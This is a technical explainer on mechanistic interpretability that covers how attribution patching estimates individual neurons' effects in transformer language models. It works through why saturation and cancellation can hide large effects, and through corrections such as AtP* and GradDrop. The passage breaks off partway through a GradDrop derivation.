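# Correcting first-order estimates of neuron effects when the effects are large

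## What a neuron's effect is and how one gradient estimates it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Much of this work starts with a search for the units that matter most to a particular behaviour. For example, when a language model completes "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain", a few of its millions of internal units account for most of the recall. A researcher can find them by altering one unit at a time and measuring how the output changes. This is reliable but takes far too long on a large model, so researchers usually estimate every unit's effect at once from a gradient, the kind of derivative also used in training, and then test only the most promising units directly. The estimate assumes that the model's output changes linearly as a unit is altered. This is nearly true for small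 changes but can be badly wrong for large ones, so a unit with a large effect can get an estimate near zero.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each position, which token comes next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of the token and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the list as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the stream as the shared channel through which the model's components exchange information. Because layers only add to the stream, every later layer can use what an earlier one added.

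A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. An attention head compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each position it can look back to, which gives one score per position. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the "value" vectors at those positions.

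The second part is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list (four times as long in many models), applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's length. A neuron is one entry of the longer list at one token position. Its value before the nonlinear function is its pre-activation, and its value afterwards is its post-activation. One common function is GELU, which multiplies its input $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The output is close to zero when $x$ is well below zero and close to $x$ when $x$ is well above it. Many newer models use a gated MLP, which *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) describes. A gated MLP computes two numbers per neuron, puts one through the nonlinear function, and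 multiplies the two together. The product is the neuron's post-activation. In either design, a neuron influences the rest of the model by adding its post-activation, times a fixed vector that belongs to that neuron, to the residual stream.

Before the stream enters attention or an MLP, a normalisation step rescales it to a standard size. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream again, converts it into one score (a logit) per vocabulary token, and applies a final softmax to turn the logits into probabilities.

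Researchers long doubted whether single neurons were worth finding, because a concept inside a network need not correspond to any one neuron. They therefore trained auxiliary models, called sparse autoencoders, that break a layer's activity into more interpretable units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons do about as well as these units. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, roughly a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. They found those neurons with a gradient-based method, so systematic errors in such methods can directly affect results like this one.

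### Measuring one neuron: activation patching

A neuron's effect is defined only relative to a comparison, which researchers make between a clean prompt that shows the behaviour and a contrasting prompt that differs in the detail of interest. *AtP*, a Google DeepMind study by Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), uses one pair in which the clean prompt gives the city as Barcelona and the contrasting prompt gives it as Beijing. The comparison also needs a metric, a single number read from the model's output that tracks the behaviour. For this pair, the natural choice is the log-probability of "Spain".

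Activation patching then goes as follows. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and record the neuron's activation, $a'$. Run it on the clean prompt, where the same neuron has activation $a$, and record the metric. Now run the clean prompt again, but when the computation reaches this neuron, overwrite $a$ with $a'$ and let everything downstream recompute. Write $M(a)$ for the metric on the clean prompt as a function of this one activation. The neuron's true effect is

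$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a).$$

If the log-probability of "Spain" drops sharply when one neuron takes its value from the Beijing prompt, the prediction depended on something that neuron carried. If the log-probability doesn't change, the prediction didn't depend on the neuron, at least not on its own. Both prompts call for the same format and the same kind of answer, so most of the model's computation is similar on both, and the patch leaves it undisturbed.

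Measuring every neuron's effect this way takes a lot of compute. After two runs to set up the comparison, each neuron needs its own forward pass (one complete run of the model from input to output). Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, where a node is one neuron at one position. Even at a hundred forward passes a second, testing every node would take about ten months for one prompt pair. A researcher who wants to know how a model recalls capitals in general needs many pairs.

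### Estimating all of them: attribution patching

The cheap alternative starts from the same function $M$. Let $\delta = a' - a$ be the change that the patch makes. If $M$ is smooth, a Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

$$M(a + \delta) = M(a) + M'(a)\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2} M''(a)\,\delta^2 + \dots$$

Subtract $M(a)$ from both sides and the left becomes the true effect. Keep only the first term on the right and the result is the first-order estimate,

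$$\hat{\Delta} = M'(a)\,\delta,$$

or in words, the gradient times the change in activation. This is attribution patching. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced it, describes the same thing as a walk along a graph: $\delta$ is the distance moved along the horizontal axis, and the gradient is the slope at the starting point.

The gradient estimate saves no time for a single neuron, but it saves time across many neurons because backpropagation computes all their derivatives together. Backpropagation starts at the metric and works backwards through the model, applying the chain rule at each step to get the derivative of the metric with respect to every intermediate value. One backward pass therefore gives $M'(a)$ for all neurons in all layers at all positions. A forward pass on the clean prompt gives each $a$, and a forward pass on the contrasting prompt gives each $a'$.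 Estimating the effects of every neuron in the model thus takes two forward passes and one backward pass, plus one subtraction and one multiplication per neuron.

Nanda estimated that patching every attention head in GPT-2 XL separately, at each position of a 100-token prompt, takes about 30,000 times as much compute as the gradient estimate. The model has 1,200 heads, so patching them takes 120,000 forward passes. He assumed that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, which makes the full gradient procedure equivalent to about four. The same model has about 307,000 MLP neurons per position, so for neurons the ratio is more than seven million.

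The derivative in this formula does not freeze the rest of the model. It holds fixed the input and every value that the neuron cannot influence, while later layers respond to the change just as they do in activation patching. So the gradient adds up every route from the neuron to the output, the direct one through the residual stream and the indirect ones through later attention heads and MLPs. (When those routes push in opposite directions they can nearly offset each other, a problem known as cancellation.)

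The estimate also depends on whether the formula uses the neuron's pre-activation or its post-activation, even though overwriting either gives the same true effect, because the pre-activation determines the post-activation. Suppose a GELU neuron has pre-activation −4 on the clean prompt and 2 on the contrasting one. Its post-activation then goes from almost exactly zero to about 1.95, which may be a large change. But GELU has a slope of only about −0.0005 at −4, so an estimate built on the pre-activation multiplies the change of 6 by almost nothing and misses nearly all of the change in post-activation. An estimate built on the post-activation uses the actual change of 1.95, so any error comes from approximating the rest of the model, not the neuron's own nonlinearity. Kramár and colleagues choose the post-activation for this reason.

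Kramár and colleagues average over many prompt pairs slightly differently for the true effect and the estimate. A neuron's true effect over a set of pairs is the absolute value of its average effect. For the estimate, they take absolute values first and then average, which makes positive estimates on some pairs less likely to cancel negative ones on others.

### Where the idea came from

The formula comes from work on running image classifiers with less compute by finding which parts of a network could be removed. It was later applied to language models.

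*PerforatedCNNs* (Figurnov, Ibraimova and colleagues, 2015) speeds up convolutional networks by computing a layer's output at only some positions of the image and filling in the rest from neighbours. To choose the positions, it measures the "impact" of each one, defined through a first-order Taylor estimate of the change in the network's loss if an output value became zero. This is attribution patching with $a' = 0$, so the change in activation is $-a$ and the size of the estimate is $|M'(a)\,a|$, the absolute value of the gradient times the activation.

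Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, independently derived the same quantity while looking for whole feature maps to delete. (A feature map is the output of one convolutional filter across the image.) They had an exact method to compare it with, called the oracle, which removes each feature map in turn and records the change in loss. VGG-16, a standard image classifier of the time, has 4,224 feature maps, and the ranking must be redone as pruning proceeds, so the oracle took too much computation to be practical. Activation patching has the same problem at a much larger scale. They also wrote down the error that their criterion ignores, which is half the squared activation times a second derivative taken somewhere between zero and the current value. They dropped this term mainly because it took too much computation,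 and partly because they expected it to be small in networks built from ReLU, a nonlinear function made of two straight pieces.

Dropping that term departed from earlier practice. Optimal Brain Damage, the pruning method LeCun and colleagues published in 1990, drops the first-order term and keeps the second-order one, on the argument that a fully trained network sits near a minimum of its loss, where the gradient averages to zero. A survey, *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), remarks that using the first-order term seems odd in view of that argument. Molchanov and colleagues explained that the signed term averages to zero over training examples but its absolute value does not, and they found the absolute value to be a good guide to what can safely be removed. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) compared first-order and second-order criteria on ResNet-18,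 found them comparable, and used the first-order one from then on because it was much faster.

Nanda brought the method to language models in a write-up of an unfinished project from his time at Anthropic, and gave much of the credit to the team he worked with there. His version replaces an activation with its value on another prompt instead of with zero, as in the pruning work, and differentiates a metric chosen for one behaviour instead of the training loss. He presented it as a way to generate hypotheses to test with stricter methods.

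I think the success of first-order estimates in pruning is only weak evidence that they are reliable enough for interpretability. Molchanov and colleagues alternated pruning with fine-tuning, which can recover much of the performance lost by deleting the wrong feature map. Interpretability research has no similar step to make up for overlooking a neuron.

### Why large changes break the estimate

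The terms that attribution patching leaves out do not shrink in step with the estimate. Halve $\delta$ and the first-order term halves, while the second-order term falls to a quarter. Double it and the imbalance runs the other way. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2} M''(a)\,\delta^2 + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac{1}{6} L\,|\delta|^3.$$

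This is the single-number version of their formula, which they state for vectors, with a matrix of second derivatives in place of $M''$. The constant $L$ limits how fast the second derivative can change between the old activation and the new one. So relative to the estimate, the first omitted term grows in proportion to the change in activation, and the bound on the rest of the error grows with the square of that change.

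A toy example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the metric is the logistic function of a single activation, $M(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The activation is 6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrasting prompt. The metric falls from 0.998 to 0.500, so the true effect is −0.498. The slope of the curve at 6 is only about 0.0025. Multiplying this slope by the change in activation, −6, gives a first-order estimate of −0.015, about 3% of the true effect.

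Smaller moves from the same starting point do less damage:

| Activation moves from 6 to | True effect | First-order estimate | Share of the true effect captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.0042 | −0.0025 | 58% |
| 4 | −0.0155 | −0.0049 | 32% |
| 2 | −0.1167 | −0.0099 | 8% |
| 0 | −0.4975 | −0.0148 | 3% |

The estimate grows in proportion to the change, but the true effect grows much faster, because the curve is a hundred times steeper at 0 than at 6 and the gradient at 6 doesn't reflect this. This is called saturation. The function is nearly flat at the clean value, so the gradient is near zero even though a large change would have a large effect.

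The logistic curve also arises in transformers. If one of an attention head's scores, $s$, varies while the others stay fixed, the softmax weight on that position is $e^s/(e^s + C)$, where $C$ is the sum of the other exponentials. This is a logistic function of $s$ shifted sideways, as both Nanda and Kramár et al. observe. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one position is therefore on the flat part of the curve, like the toy activation at 6. The final softmax behaves the same way when only two tokens are in contention, since the probability of one is then the logistic function of its logit minus the other's.

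That last case shows that the error depends on the metric as well as on the neuron. If the activation in the example were itself the gap between two logits, and the metric were that same gap, the true effect and the estimate would both be −6. Kramár and colleagues point out that the logit difference may in this way make attribution patching look more accurate than it is. They used the negative log-probability for their own results.

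Nanda lists five nonlinear steps in real models that can make a linear estimate inaccurate: the attention softmax, the MLP's nonlinear function, the multiplication of attention weights by value vectors, normalisation, and the final softmax. A neuron's post-activation has already passed its own nonlinear function, but its effect still has to pass through all of these later in the model. The estimate is usually still good because one neuron contributes little to the residual stream. Normalisation, for example, cancels any change along the stream's current direction and, apart from a constant rescaling, barely affects changes at right angles to it. In a space of thousands of dimensions, one neuron's small contribution will mostly be at right angles to the rest. Consistent with this, Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 Small found the approximation good for small pieces, such as the outputs of individual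 heads, and bad for the whole residual stream. Those experiments did not test single neurons, though his reasoning suggests the approximation should work for them too. Likely exceptions are neurons whose activation changes a lot between the two prompts, or whose output feeds a saturated function.

### Why a missed neuron is worse than an overestimated one

Researchers usually check the estimates by sorting all neurons by the absolute size of their estimates and running activation patching on them from the top down. Kramár and colleagues call this step verification. More recently, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used a gradient-based score to collect a broad set of candidate neurons and then tested them by intervention.

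Verification affects the two kinds of error very differently, and the toy example can produce both. If the two prompts swap roles, the activation starts at 0 and moves to 6. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the estimate is 1.5, about three times the true effect of 0.498. An effect that large is impossible, because the metric always stays between 0 and 1. But the overestimate does almost no harm, because it puts the neuron near the top of the list. The researcher then patches the neuron, which takes one forward pass, and replaces the estimate with the exact measurement.

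In the original direction the estimate is −0.015, so the neuron ranks below every neuron with a larger estimate, including many whose true effects may be thirty times smaller than its own. If the researcher stops verifying before reaching this neuron, they never patch it and have no sign that they missed it. This error is a false negative. Checking further down the list would eventually expose it, but Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) point out in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that checking every estimate requires all the computation the gradient was supposed to avoid. Nanda and Kramár and colleagues both conclude that false negatives are the errors to worry about.

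A bad estimate causes a neuron to be missed only if it ranks the neuron too low to be checked. If every other neuron in the model had an estimate below 0.001, the toy neuron would still rank first at 0.015, and verification would find its true effect at the first attempt. An estimate can be wrong by a factor of thirty without causing a miss, while an error of only a factor of three can push a neuron just below the point where checking stops. The toy example starts on the flattest part of its curve by design, so it doesn't show how often real neurons end up there. Finding out requires comparing the true and estimated rankings on actual models.

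## The view that one gradient plus checking finds nearly all large neurons

The simplest response to missed neurons is to keep the estimate as it is. Supporters accept that a gradient can badly misestimate a neuron's effect, but they expect this to be rare for neurons with large effects. Checking should then find nearly all of these neurons, and supporters would use any spare computation to check further down the list rather than to make a more elaborate estimate.

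*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model compares numbers, is a recent example of this practice. The researchers ranked the neurons in two MLP layers by plain attribution patching and kept the twelve that reached the top twenty in both test cases. To test their rankings, they froze the top neurons as a group on fresh examples and compared the result with freezing randomly chosen neurons. This test shows whether the chosen neurons matter together, but it can't identify a neuron that the ranking wrongly left out.

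### Why a straight line suits single neurons

Nanda expected the method to work well for small, targeted patches, such as the output of one important neuron, because one neuron changes the residual stream only slightly. He expected it to work best near the end of a circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour), where few nonlinear steps remain before the metric. He was less hopeful about circuits in which a few MLPs matter a lot, since he thought these were more likely to be saturated.

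Using the post-activation also avoids any error from the neuron's own nonlinear function. Zhang and Wang object that this does not reduce most of the error, which arises in downstream layers, although their comparison concerned pre-activations.

Nanda also argued that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching fails as well. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to produce the right answer. Replacing one changes nothing because the other still works, so each neuron's true effect is zero. A near-zero estimate is then correct, even though a researcher might want to know about both neurons. A better gradient can't help, since the problem comes from patching one neuron at a time.

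### The Pythia sweep

The most thorough test of this view on neurons comes from Kramár and colleagues. They compared estimates with true effects in four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released research models, with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. Every MLP neuron at every token position counted separately, which makes about five million neurons in the largest model even on a seven-token prompt. The prompts came in three sets:

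| Set | Clean prompt | Contrasting prompt | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Gives Barcelona as the city and asks for the country | The same, with Beijing | 1 |
| Random | "Her biggest worry was the festival might suffer and people might erroneously" | "also think that there should be the same rules or regulations when it" | 1 |
| "a/an" | Asks someone to pick up an object that takes "a", such as a boat | The same, with an object that takes "an", such as an apple | 100 |

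The city pair tests recall of a fact, which earlier research had linked to early MLPs and a few late attention heads, so it is close to the MLP-heavy case that worried Nanda. Kramár and colleagues suspected that such a neat comparison might make the method look better than it is, so they added the random pair, two unrelated snippets from the Pile, a large text collection. The patch replaces a neuron's activation on the clean snippet with its activation on the other. The "a/an" set combines ten objects of each kind, and every prompt includes two worked examples because the smaller models did poorly without them.

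Their measure, the cost of verified recall, is the number of forward passes needed to find the $K$ neurons with the largest true effects, counting both the estimates and the verification. Let $r_i$ be the place in the estimated ranking of the neuron with the $i$-th largest true effect, and let $C$ be the cost of computing the estimates. Then

$$\text{cost}(K) = C + \max_{i \le K} r_i.$$

With a perfect ranking that took no computation, finding the top $K$ neurons would take exactly $K$ forward passes. The measure is strict because it takes a maximum, so one badly misranked neuron can determine the whole result. If the neuron with the third-largest effect is ranked 50,000th, finding the top three, ten or hundred neurons takes at least 50,000 forward passes, even if every other neuron is ranked correctly.

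The plain estimate clearly beat every method that didn't use gradients. The crudest method patched neurons in random order. Others patched many neurons at once, in fixed blocks or random subsets, and used the combined effects to decide which neurons to test individually. The gradient methods were only somewhat less effective on the random pair than on the city pair. Kramár and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that the methods don't depend on a closely matched comparison.

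To see how much of the checking was due to a few bad misses, they also measured how much was needed to find only 90% of the top $K$ neurons. In the example above, the researcher could then ignore the neuron at place 50,000 and find the other nine of the top ten almost at once. They compared the two targets on the city pair in Pythia-12B and concluded that the misses were a small minority.

Kramár and colleagues drew this conclusion about AtP\*, their corrected version of the method, not about the plain estimate. A 90% target is also met whether the method misses one of the top hundred neurons or ten. For the plain estimate, the closest thing to a count of misses comes from the same city pair, where they single out three neurons with large effects that moved up the ranking dramatically under GradDrop, their correction for cancellation. Three is more usefully compared with the number of neurons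 a researcher hopes to find, which may be only ten or a hundred, than with five million.

They also condensed each compute curve into a single number, the geometric average of actual compute divided by ideal compute. The average weights each $K$ by $1/K$, so values from 1 to 10 count for about as much as values from 11 to 100. GradDrop scored worse than the plain estimate on this measure, even though it reduced misses, because it requires many extra backward passes before any checking starts. Whether the plain estimate is good enough therefore depends partly on how much a researcher minds an occasional miss.

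### Why averaging over prompts helps

Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* for a single prompt pair and the plain estimate for neurons averaged over many pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. It requires a neuron's direct and indirect effects to offset each other almost exactly, which a different prompt can easily prevent.

Suppose a neuron has a true effect of −0.5 on each of 100 pairs. The estimate is accurate on 80 of them, but cancellation reduces it to zero on the other 20. Because the method averages absolute values, the neuron still gets a score of 0.4 and probably stays near the top of the list. On the "a/an" prompts, the plain estimate performed well, and averaging reduced the benefit of GradDrop. The other correction in AtP\* applies only to attention, so AtP\* could improve little on the plain estimate for neurons.

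Averaging doesn't remove errors that recur. If a neuron feeds a saturated function on every prompt, its estimate is too small every time, and so is the average. Zhang and colleagues found that errors can recur across prompts in attention heads. They compared each head's errors on two halves of a prompt set, for three tasks in two models, and the correlation between the halves ranged from 0.57 to 0.81. The "a/an" result is more direct evidence for neurons, but all of its prompts share one template. More varied prompts might disrupt cancellation more often, or more neurons might matter on only a few of them.

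### The ten largest neurons in Gemma-2-9B

Zhang and colleagues also measured neurons in Gemma-2-9B. They patched all 14,336 neurons in each of three layers, on 100 prompts for each of three tasks: choosing the right name to complete a sentence, completing a fact, and making a verb agree with its subject. They counted each neuron once per prompt, not once per token position. They were testing a method that uses some exact measurements to improve the remaining estimates. The baseline checked roughly 256 neurons with the largest estimates in each layer, under 2% of the total, and left the other estimates unchanged. Both methods had nearly perfect recall of the ten largest true effects.

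This is good evidence for combining a gradient with checking, but not for the gradient's ranking alone. A top-ten neuron with only the 200th-largest estimate still counts as found, because the baseline checks it. Zhang and colleagues describe recall for neurons only in words, without a figure, and only for the top ten in each layer. Their metric was the difference between two logits, which can make a linear estimate look more accurate than it generally is.

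Their error figures help to fill in the picture below the top ten. They added up the absolute errors over all neurons in a layer and divided by the sum of the absolute true effects. On a subset of 30 prompts per task, the results were:

| Task | Error of the plain estimate | Error after checking the largest estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1.47% | 1.29% |
| Facts | 1.83% | 1.73% |
| Verb agreement | 1.40% | 0.91% |

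These totals limit how large a missed neuron can be. If a neuron's estimate is zero, its whole effect counts as error, so in a layer with a total error of 1.83%, a neuron with a zero estimate can't account for more than 1.83% of the layer's total effect. But an average neuron accounts for only 0.007%, so a neuron with more than 250 times the average effect could still get an estimate of zero. The figures are also averages over prompts and layers, so the error must be larger in some individual cases.

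Checking the largest estimates removed only 6% of the error on facts and 12% on names, so most of the error came from neurons with small estimates. The baseline could have missed a few large neurons or made small errors on thousands of unimportant ones. Near-perfect recall suggests the second explanation. The new method, which adds the same constant to every unmeasured estimate, lowered the average error by up to 26% relative to the baseline. This also suggests the second explanation, because a single constant can correct a small error that many neurons share but would do almost nothing for a few large misses.

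Zhang and colleagues also found low total error on two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, using the same three tasks as for Gemma. Across all nine combinations of model and task, the average error was below 2% after at most 16 checks per layer, and in seven of them it was below 2% with no checks.

Another of their results is a reason to be wary of corrections, which can make the estimates more accurate on average but make the components with the largest effects harder to find. In one test on attention heads, a method that used estimated curvature to choose which heads to check lowered the average error by 11%, but recall of the ten largest effects fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

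### Poor agreement outside neurons

The most striking evidence against the plain estimate comes from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They applied attribution patching to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. For a small model that completes Python documentation strings, they plotted the estimates against the true effects and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27, meaning that a straight-line fit explained about a quarter of the variation. The line had a slope of 0.531, which they took as a sign that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects.

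They then took one outlying edge and moved it gradually from its old activation to its new one. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the gradient at the start overestimated the total change. The other outliers followed the same pattern, and verification removes overestimates like these.

The slope is weaker evidence of overestimation than it seems, because a best-fit line through loosely related numbers tends to be shallow. For an ordinary least-squares fit, an $R^2$ of 0.27 and a slope of 0.531 imply that the estimates and the true effects were about equally spread out. Swapping the two variables would give a slope of $0.27/0.531 \approx 0.51$, and by the same reasoning the estimates would seem about half as large as the true effects. The evidence for overestimation therefore comes from the outlying edges that Syed and colleagues traced individually. The estimates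 for other edges could have been too small.

This result is only weak evidence about neurons, because the model had four attention layers and no MLPs. Even there, the poor estimates still gave a useful ranking. Averaged over three tasks, ranking edges by their estimated effects recovered known circuits better than ACDC, a much slower method that uses activation patching.

Harmful errors do appear in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. The researchers patched whole layers. In a model called GR00T N1.7, estimates and true effects were closely correlated (0.946). In another, π0.5, one type of change to the input had a negative true effect but the largest positive estimate of any type. For the other types, the estimates fell further short of the true effects in later layers.

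A whole layer is a much larger patch than a neuron, and Nanda had already warned that the approximation would be worse for large patches. The study is more worrying as evidence that an approximation that works well in one model may not work well in another. Kramár and colleagues also say they can't rule out different behaviour in models outside the Pythia family, especially the most advanced ones.

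### What a few missed neurons could mean

A low miss rate is less reassuring if the missed neurons are among the most important. The three that Kramár and colleagues singled out were the largest misses they found on the city pair. If around a hundred neurons are enough to control a behaviour, as Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement, an explanation that lacks even two or three of the largest could omit an essential step.

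It is hard to tell how often this happens, because the only sure test is to patch every neuron. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues based their neuron results on only two individual prompt pairs and one template. Zhang and colleagues covered many more prompts but only three layers per model. Neither set of experiments gives a reliable miss rate for the varied prompts an interpretability researcher might choose.

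As a partial substitute for patching every component, Kramár and colleagues estimate how large an undiscovered effect could be. They set aside the components with the largest estimates (the top 1,024 in their example) and repeatedly patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of subsets that include it with that of subsets that don't. A large difference suggests that the component matters. Each forward pass provides information about every remaining component, so the method can cover millions without a separate run for each. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any component outside the top group.

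In an example with a large miss, the procedure found it fairly early. In another with no large miss, the limit kept falling with more samples. The procedure works best over many prompt pairs, where it can take far less computation than checking 1,024 components on every pair. It assumes that the effect of patching a subset is roughly the sum of its members' separate effects. When components interact, the comparison is biased, and the bias grows with subset size.

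## The view that two specific defects hide large neurons

Kramár and colleagues agree that a single gradient is enough to find most of the components that matter. They trace the remaining misses to saturation, where a function is nearly flat at the clean value, and to cancellation, where a component's effects along different routes to the output nearly offset each other. AtP\* corrects each problem separately.

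If this diagnosis is right, researchers can fix the plain estimate with two fairly simple changes in the places where it fails, rather than finding a better approximation everywhere. For neurons, however, only the repair for cancellation changes the estimate.

### Saturation and the query-key fix

The fix for saturation applies to attention. Kramár and colleagues treat each head's query and key vectors at each token position as separate components, which a researcher can patch like neurons. On the city pair in Pythia-12B, the plain estimate ranked many queries and keys far too low. Patching many of these changed the head's attention weights substantially, which suggests that saturation caused the low rankings.

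Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9975 on one position, and the key from the contrasting prompt lowers that position's score by 6. As in the earlier logistic example, the weight falls by 0.4975, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.015.

The query-key fix computes this step exactly. To estimate the effect of a query, take the query from the contrasting prompt, combine it with the keys from the clean prompt, and run the softmax to get new attention weights. Then multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, and add up the results:

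$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{query}} = \sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_k}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the clean weight on position $k$ and $w'_k$ is the new weight. In the example, the fix uses the actual change of −0.4975 where the plain estimate uses −0.015. The fix still approximates everything after the softmax linearly. The head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so it is linear in the weights, and any remaining error comes from further downstream.

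Keys take more work because every later position can attend to the same key, so the fix has to recompute the weights at each of those positions and add up the effects. Doing this separately for every key in a prompt of $T$ tokens takes a number of operations proportional to $T^3$. Changing one score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to one another, so Kramár and colleagues reduce this to $T^2$ by computing only the new weight on the patched position and rescaling the rest. Correcting all the queries and keys in the model takes less compute than two forward passes.

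For attention components on the city pair, the query-key fix accounted for most of the reduction in misses, and GradDrop added less.

### Why the query-key fix leaves neurons unchanged

The same saturated softmax can make the estimate for a neuron too small. If the neuron writes to the residual stream at a position where a later head computes a key, patching the neuron can lower that head's score by 6, just as patching the key directly can. The plain estimate then captures only about 3% of the change in attention weight along that route.

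The query-key fix doesn't help, because it replaces only the estimate for the query or key itself. A neuron's estimate is still $M'(a)\,\delta$, and the ordinary backward pass computes $M'(a)$ using the slope of the softmax on the clean prompt. *Echo* (2026), a paper on recall without stored keys and values, derives how a head's output responds to a small change in its query:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,V^{\top} S\,K.$$

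The matrices $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values, $d_k$ is the dimension of a key, and $S$ is the matrix of the softmax's derivatives. As the head concentrates its weight on one position, $S$ shrinks towards zero. Any gradient that passes back through the query to an earlier neuron includes $S$ as a factor, even if the researcher has corrected the query's own estimate.

Kramár and colleagues' advice reflects this: for averages over many prompts, they recommend the query-key fix for attention components but not for neurons.

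The importance of this gap depends on how far one neuron can move an attention score. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of interventions on a model's internal state, notes that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only when its score changes by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is about 6 for a weight of 0.0025. Most neurons probably can't move a score that far because each contributes little to the residual stream, and the gradient is more accurate for smaller moves.

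*Whose Effect Is It?* also reports that replacing a model's whole state while holding the attention weights fixed preserved 90% of the effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on changes in attention weights. This suggests that saturated attention is not a major source of error for neurons, but it doesn't rule out individual cases, because the remaining 10% could include nearly all of one neuron's effect.

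Kramár and colleagues do describe a version of the fix that applies to neurons, as part of a method for estimating the effects of edges. They define the effect of an edge from a neuron to a key as the effect of changing the key by the amount that patching the neuron would change it if everything in between were held fixed. The query-key fix can then recompute the softmax for that change. For an edge between two neurons, a similar "MLP fix" estimates the change in the later neuron's pre-activation and then applies that neuron's nonlinear function exactly.

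To first order, a neuron's total effect is the sum of the effects of all the edges leaving it, including its direct connection to the output. So a researcher could in principle correct each edge's effect and add up the results to estimate the neuron's effect. This would correct only the first nonlinear step on each route, and the number of edges between neurons grows with the square of the number of neurons. Kramár and colleagues work out how much computation the edge method takes, but they don't test its accuracy.

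### How a small error can hide a large effect

A neuron's direct effect, through the residual stream alone, and its indirect effect, through later attention heads and MLPs, can easily have opposite signs, because later components sometimes adjust to make up for a change in an earlier one. Write the true effect as

$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{dir}} + \Delta_{\text{ind}}.$$

Suppose the gradient gets the direct effect right but multiplies the indirect effect by $1 + \varepsilon$. The estimate is then $\Delta + \varepsilon\,\Delta_{\text{ind}}$, and its error as a share of the true effect is

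$$\frac{\hat{\Delta} - \Delta}{\Delta} = \varepsilon\,\frac{\Delta_{\text{ind}}}{\Delta}.$$

When the indirect effect is several times as large as the total, it magnifies the error by the same factor.

For example, suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.8, all through one later layer, so its true total effect is 0.2. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −0.99, an error of about 24%, the estimated total is only 0.01. The error in the total is about 95%, because the indirect effect is four times as large as the total. A researcher who checks neurons in order of estimated effect, largest first, may never reach this one.

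Nothing in this example is saturated, and both routes have large gradients. A 24% error on one route matters only because the two routes' effects nearly cancel.

### GradDrop step by step

GradDrop prevents the offset by removing one layer at a time from the backward pass. For a model with $L$ layers, it works as follows:

1. Run the clean and contrasting prompts forward as usual, and record the change in each neuron's activation.
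2. Choose a layer $\ell$ and run the backward pass with the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream set to zero. This removes every route that passes through the layer and leaves all other routes as they were.
3. Multiply each neuron's new gradient by its change in activation to get an estimate $\hat{\Delta}_\ell$.
4. Repeat for every layer, take the absolute value of each estimate, and combine them.

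For one prompt pair, the combined estimate is

$$\hat{c}_{\text{GD}} = \frac{L}{L-1}\cdot\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat{\Delta}_\ell\right| = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat{\Delta}_\ell\right|.$$

For a set of pairs, the method averages this quantity. The factor $L/(L-1)$ is needed because one of the $L$ backward passes removes the neuron's own layer. This cuts every route from the neuron to the output, including the direct one, so the estimate for that pass is always zero. Without the factor, a neuron with only a direct effect would get an estimate slightly below the plain one.

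For the neuron in the example, the 12 backward passes give:

| Layer removed | What remains | Absolute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own layer | Nothing | 0 |
| The layer that carries the indirect effect | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Each of the other ten layers | 1.0 − 0.99 | 0.01 |

The absolute estimates add up to 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives 0.10, which is ten times the plain estimate but only half the true effect.

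GradDrop gets this result without making either route more accurate. Suppose each indirect route passes through only one later layer and opposes the direct effect, and the plain estimate has the same sign as the direct effect. The formula then simplifies to

$$\hat{c}_{\text{GD}} = |\hat{\Delta}| + \frac{|\hat{\Delta}_{\text{ind}}|}{L-1}.$$

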